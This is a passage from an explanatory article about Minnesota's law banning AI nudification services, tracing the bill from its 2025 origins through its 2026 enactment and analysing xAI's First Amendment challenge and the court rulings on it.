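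An injured person could sue for triple damages, including for mental anguish, plus punitive damages, attorney fees and a court order. The attorney general could also enforce the law. Each unlawful access, download or use would carry a civil penalty of at least $500,000, according to Premo's summary, though several news reports said "up to" $500,000. With that minimum, two unlawful downloads would have cost an operator at least $1 million.

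The definition was broad in some ways. It did not mention consent and, unlike the 2023 law, did not require the result to look realistic or the person to be identifiable. Wayne Unger, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, told the Associated Press that legislators would have to narrow it, Insurance Journal reported.

It was also somewhat unclear whether the bill's wording covered face-swapping, the technique used on Kelley's photographs. Software that puts a woman's face into an existing pornographic video reveals nothing the video didn't already show, so a court could have applied the bill only by treating her clothed photograph, rather than the video, as the original. The 2023 law avoids this problem by expressly covering images that present another person's body as the victim's.

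SF 1119 could not have helped Kelley sue over the images she discovered in 2024, because it applied only to claims arising on or after August 1, 2025. Enforcing it against foreign companies would also have been difficult. DeepSwap's website referred to Hong Kong in July 2025 and later gave an address in Dublin. Maye Quade acknowledged the difficulty and told CNBC that a federal response would be more appropriate. She also planned to share her proposal with legislators in other states, so that as many as possible could act if Congress did not.

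The Senate Judiciary and Public Safety Committee heard the bill on February 19. Hurley testified that she had never taken or exchanged nude pictures, but that a website had made convincing ones of her. The committee did not vote that day. By April 1 it had recommended an amended version and sent it to the Commerce and Consumer Protection Committee, according to LegiPlex's *Minnesota Senate Bill SF1119*. The bill got no further that year.

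When Maye Quade held her February news conference, the bill had no House version, and she had given it to Stephenson to consider. Jessica Hanson, a DFLer from Burnsville, later sponsored its companion, HF 1606. SF 1119 carried over to the next year, and the Senate substituted HF 1606 for it on April 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The resulting law therefore has a House number and a 2026 date, although Maye Quade's bill was more than a year old by then.

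## The 2026 ban on nudification services and the lawsuit against it

Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author in the House, brought HF 1606 before the House commerce committee on February 19, 2026. Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley testified. Hanson told the committee that nudification tools were helping sexual predators profit while they harmed people, particularly children. "We are already arriving too late to this work, folks," she said, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

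Children had become a larger part of the argument for the bill. Committee handouts described boys in several states who had made fake nudes of classmates from prom photos and passed them around at school. In March, RAINN told the House judiciary committee about a study of an image-editing tool on a prominent social media site, which estimated that people used the tool to make about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in its first 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The tool was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. "Sexualized" is a broader category than "nudified", so the study doesn't show how many of those images the bill would have covered.

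The House passed HF 1606 on April 23 with one dissenting vote, and the Senate passed it unanimously on April 29, for a combined vote of 197 to 1. Governor Walz signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1 as chapter 72 of the 2026 session laws.

The final text was narrower than the bill Maye Quade had introduced in 2025. It added requirements that the fake look realistic and that the person in it be identifiable. The law professor Wayne Unger had said legislators would have to narrow the definition. Legislators also changed the $500,000 penalty from a minimum to a maximum, but they did not add an exception for people who consent.

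### What the law prohibits

Chapter 72 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to nudify an image or video, or from nudifying one on a user's behalf. The ban covers small companies and products that weren't designed for nudification, and it applies regardless of what the owner or operator knew or intended.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying in two parts. The new image must show an intimate part that an original, unaltered image of an identifiable person did not show. It must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. A person can be identifiable from the image itself or from personal information displayed with it. The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in the state's criminal code, which lists the primary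 genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

This wording probably covers face-swapping, which the 2025 bill had left in doubt. The altered image is now compared with an original picture of the identifiable person, such as a clothed photograph from social media, and the test is whether viewers would think the body is hers. It doesn't matter that the body came from an existing pornographic video.

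A separate clause bars anyone, not just the owner, from advertising or promoting a nudification service. RAINN had told legislators that such services advertised on mainstream social media with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want".

The main exception is for services that require a user's "technical skill", which the law defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment. This protects software in which a person does the work by hand. The exception depends on what the service requires, so a one-click app would not be exempt just because a skilled artist used it. A program that offers both manual editing and a one-line AI command would be harder to classify.

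A person depicted in an unlawfully nudified image can sue for up to three times their actual damages, including damages for mental anguish, plus punitive damages, attorney fees and a court order. Unlike the 2023 law, chapter 72 doesn't require proof that anyone shared the image. It covers only claims that arise on or after August 1, 2026.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money is meant for grants to groups that help crime victims. *Act Summary* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) notes that legislators changed the grant provisions in another law that session.

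The law covers services and their advertisers, so merely using a nudification app does not violate it. In May 2026 a separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), proposed to make nudifying another person's image a crime.

### Two test cases

Suppose a man uploads a coworker's holiday photo to an app built for nudification, and it returns a nude image of her. The app's owner has broken the law even if the man never shows the image to anyone. The exception does not apply, because uploading a photo takes no particular skill. If he does this with ten photos, the owner faces penalties of up to $5 million. The law clearly applies here, but it would be difficult to find the owner and collect the money, especially if the owner is abroad.

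Now suppose he asks a general image generator to put the same coworker, who was wearing a winter coat, in a bikini. The picture would almost certainly show her inner thighs, which the coat had covered and which are on the list of intimate parts. If the picture is realistic, the ban appears to apply, even though many people would not call the result a nude.

xAI used this kind of case against the law, arguing that it reaches images with no nudity in them. Attorney General Ellison's office did not deny that it does. Its brief contrasts a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed person whom software has put in one, and states that the ban covers only the second. In the state's view, the injury is to a person's choice about how much of their body to show. That is a coherent reason for the rule, but it means that the "nudification" ban covers some ordinary beachwear. The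 state also argued that the meaning of "intimate part" is a question for Minnesota's own courts, which could read the term more narrowly.

### The free-speech dispute

xAI sued Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. The company makes the chatbot Grok and an image and video generator, Grok Imagine. It called the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", CBS News reported. xAI accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent, and said its own rules already forbid users to make them. Its objection was that the law would also stop lawful images. The company said it would have to limit its service in Minnesota, which would affect satire, restored family photographs and other creative projects, according to MPR News. Ellison's office replied that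 the ban does not touch restored family photographs.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts examine the law. If the law restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass. Ellison argues that the law regulates a product feature, and that courts should apply the easier test of whether it burdens substantially more speech than necessary. His brief borrows from an earlier copyright case, in which a court compared software for breaking digital locks to lock picks for burgling a bookstore. By that reasoning, selling the lock picks isn't speech, even if the burglar wants to read the books.

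The comparison is only partly convincing. To tell whether a company has broken the Minnesota law, someone has to look at the picture and ask what it shows, whom it depicts and how real it looks. xAI therefore has a serious argument that the law is based on content. Ellison's office says the law would also survive the stricter test.

A law can fail that test if a less restrictive one would work as well. xAI pointed to the 2023 deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, which both deal with images after someone shares them. The state compared that approach to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also argued, as Maye Quade had in 2025, that the harm to a person's dignity occurs when the software makes the image.

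But the brief also contends that Grok Imagine disseminates an image as soon as the user receives it, much as Maye Quade had argued about nudification websites. If so, the 2023 law may already apply, which makes the new one look less necessary. The state's best answer is probably that an automated service could often avoid liability under the 2023 law because that law requires knowledge.

xAI also complained that the law has no exception for images with political, artistic, journalistic or medical value, and gave the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Ellison's office answered that people could still make the picture with a program such as Photoshop, and that the realism requirement exempts all parody anyway, because nobody could reasonably take parody as fact.

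The second answer goes too far. The legal test is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the politician, not whether they would believe the scene happened. Viewers could believe that a photorealistic chest on a politician riding a bear was the politician's own, even if they knew the scene was fake. The first answer is stronger, though it leaves satirists who can't use editing software with fewer options than those who can.

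The law also has no exception for consenting adults. Alan Rozenshtein, the University of Minnesota law professor, argued in 2025 that people have a right to create erotic images for their own use. The state responded that a consenting adult can take a nude photo instead. That does not help someone who agrees to a fake because she doesn't want to pose for a real photo. Still, the state can argue that such cases are rare compared with the abuse. In one study that RAINN cited, fewer than half of nudification apps asked whether the person in the picture had consented.

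xAI's most practical objection is that a company can be liable even if it bans nudification and enforces the ban. No filter is perfect. If one stopped 99.9 percent of 100,000 attempts, the 100 that got through could bring penalties of up to $50 million. A cautious company might switch off image editing altogether, and Minnesotans would lose lawful uses along with the unlawful ones.

Ellison's office replied with xAI's own figures. The company reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that there had been 244 arrests. The state argued that this showed xAI knows how to identify abuse but has failed to stop it. The figures show a serious problem, but detecting abuse afterward is easier than blocking every attempt in advance. The state's better evidence is xAI's statement that it can selectively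 turn off the relevant image-editing feature. Maye Quade had made a similar point about Facebook's AI tool in 2025.

The state also questioned whether xAI could make these arguments. It argued in its brief that the company has no speech of its own at stake and can't speak for users who want to nudify people, because it bans and even sues them. But xAI was also defending other users, such as satirists, whose work the law might block, which weakens the state's argument.

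A stronger argument is that xAI asked the court to reject the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so to win, it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Sexual images of children and obscene images have no First Amendment protection, so the law has many legitimate uses. xAI offered examples of lawful images but, according to the state, no figures on how common they are.

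Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, another federal law, could matter later. It generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides, and chapter 72 expressly leaves that protection in place. A company could claim immunity by arguing that its users, not its software, create the fake nudes. Ellison's First Amendment argument may strengthen that claim, because he contends in his brief that Grok Imagine merely helps users generate content.

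### The court rulings

xAI first asked for an emergency order to keep the law from taking effect. U.S. District Judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31. Frank (2026), in *Order*, pointed out that the company had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it was due to take effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He cited the trial court's decision in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to the election section of Maye Quade's 2023 law, where delay had also counted against the plaintiffs.

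Frank then considered a preliminary injunction, which required xAI to show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The state argued that the company had alleged only financial losses and could have sued much sooner. Walz had signed a Minnesota ban on prediction markets on May 26, and its opponents had all sued by June 3 and got a ruling before August 1.

On September 4 Frank ruled for the state again. He found that xAI's delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State". He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left the First Amendment question for later in the case, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI gave notice of an appeal. Frank also declined to block the law during the appeal,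 Miller (2026) reported on September 9 in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*.

However, the 8th Circuit, the federal appeals court in St. Louis, granted xAI an injunction on October 2 that put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cited CBS Minnesota.

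Courts usually consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so the order is a bad sign for the state. It is also somewhat surprising, because Ellison had cited a 2026 decision in which the same court required separate proof of irreparable harm even in a free-speech case. The court gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges doubted the law itself or Frank's treatment of the delay.

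In its original motion, xAI asked the court to bar enforcement only against xAI, so other companies may not be able to rely on the injunction, although news reports describe the whole law as on hold. Ellison is the only defendant, and an order against him would not ordinarily stop a victim from suing a service herself. The order does not settle whether it protects other companies or blocks victims' lawsuits.

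The law was in force for about nine weeks before the appeals court acted, with no reported penalties, but it still had some effect. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the September ruling. No decision on the appeal had emerged by early December 2026.
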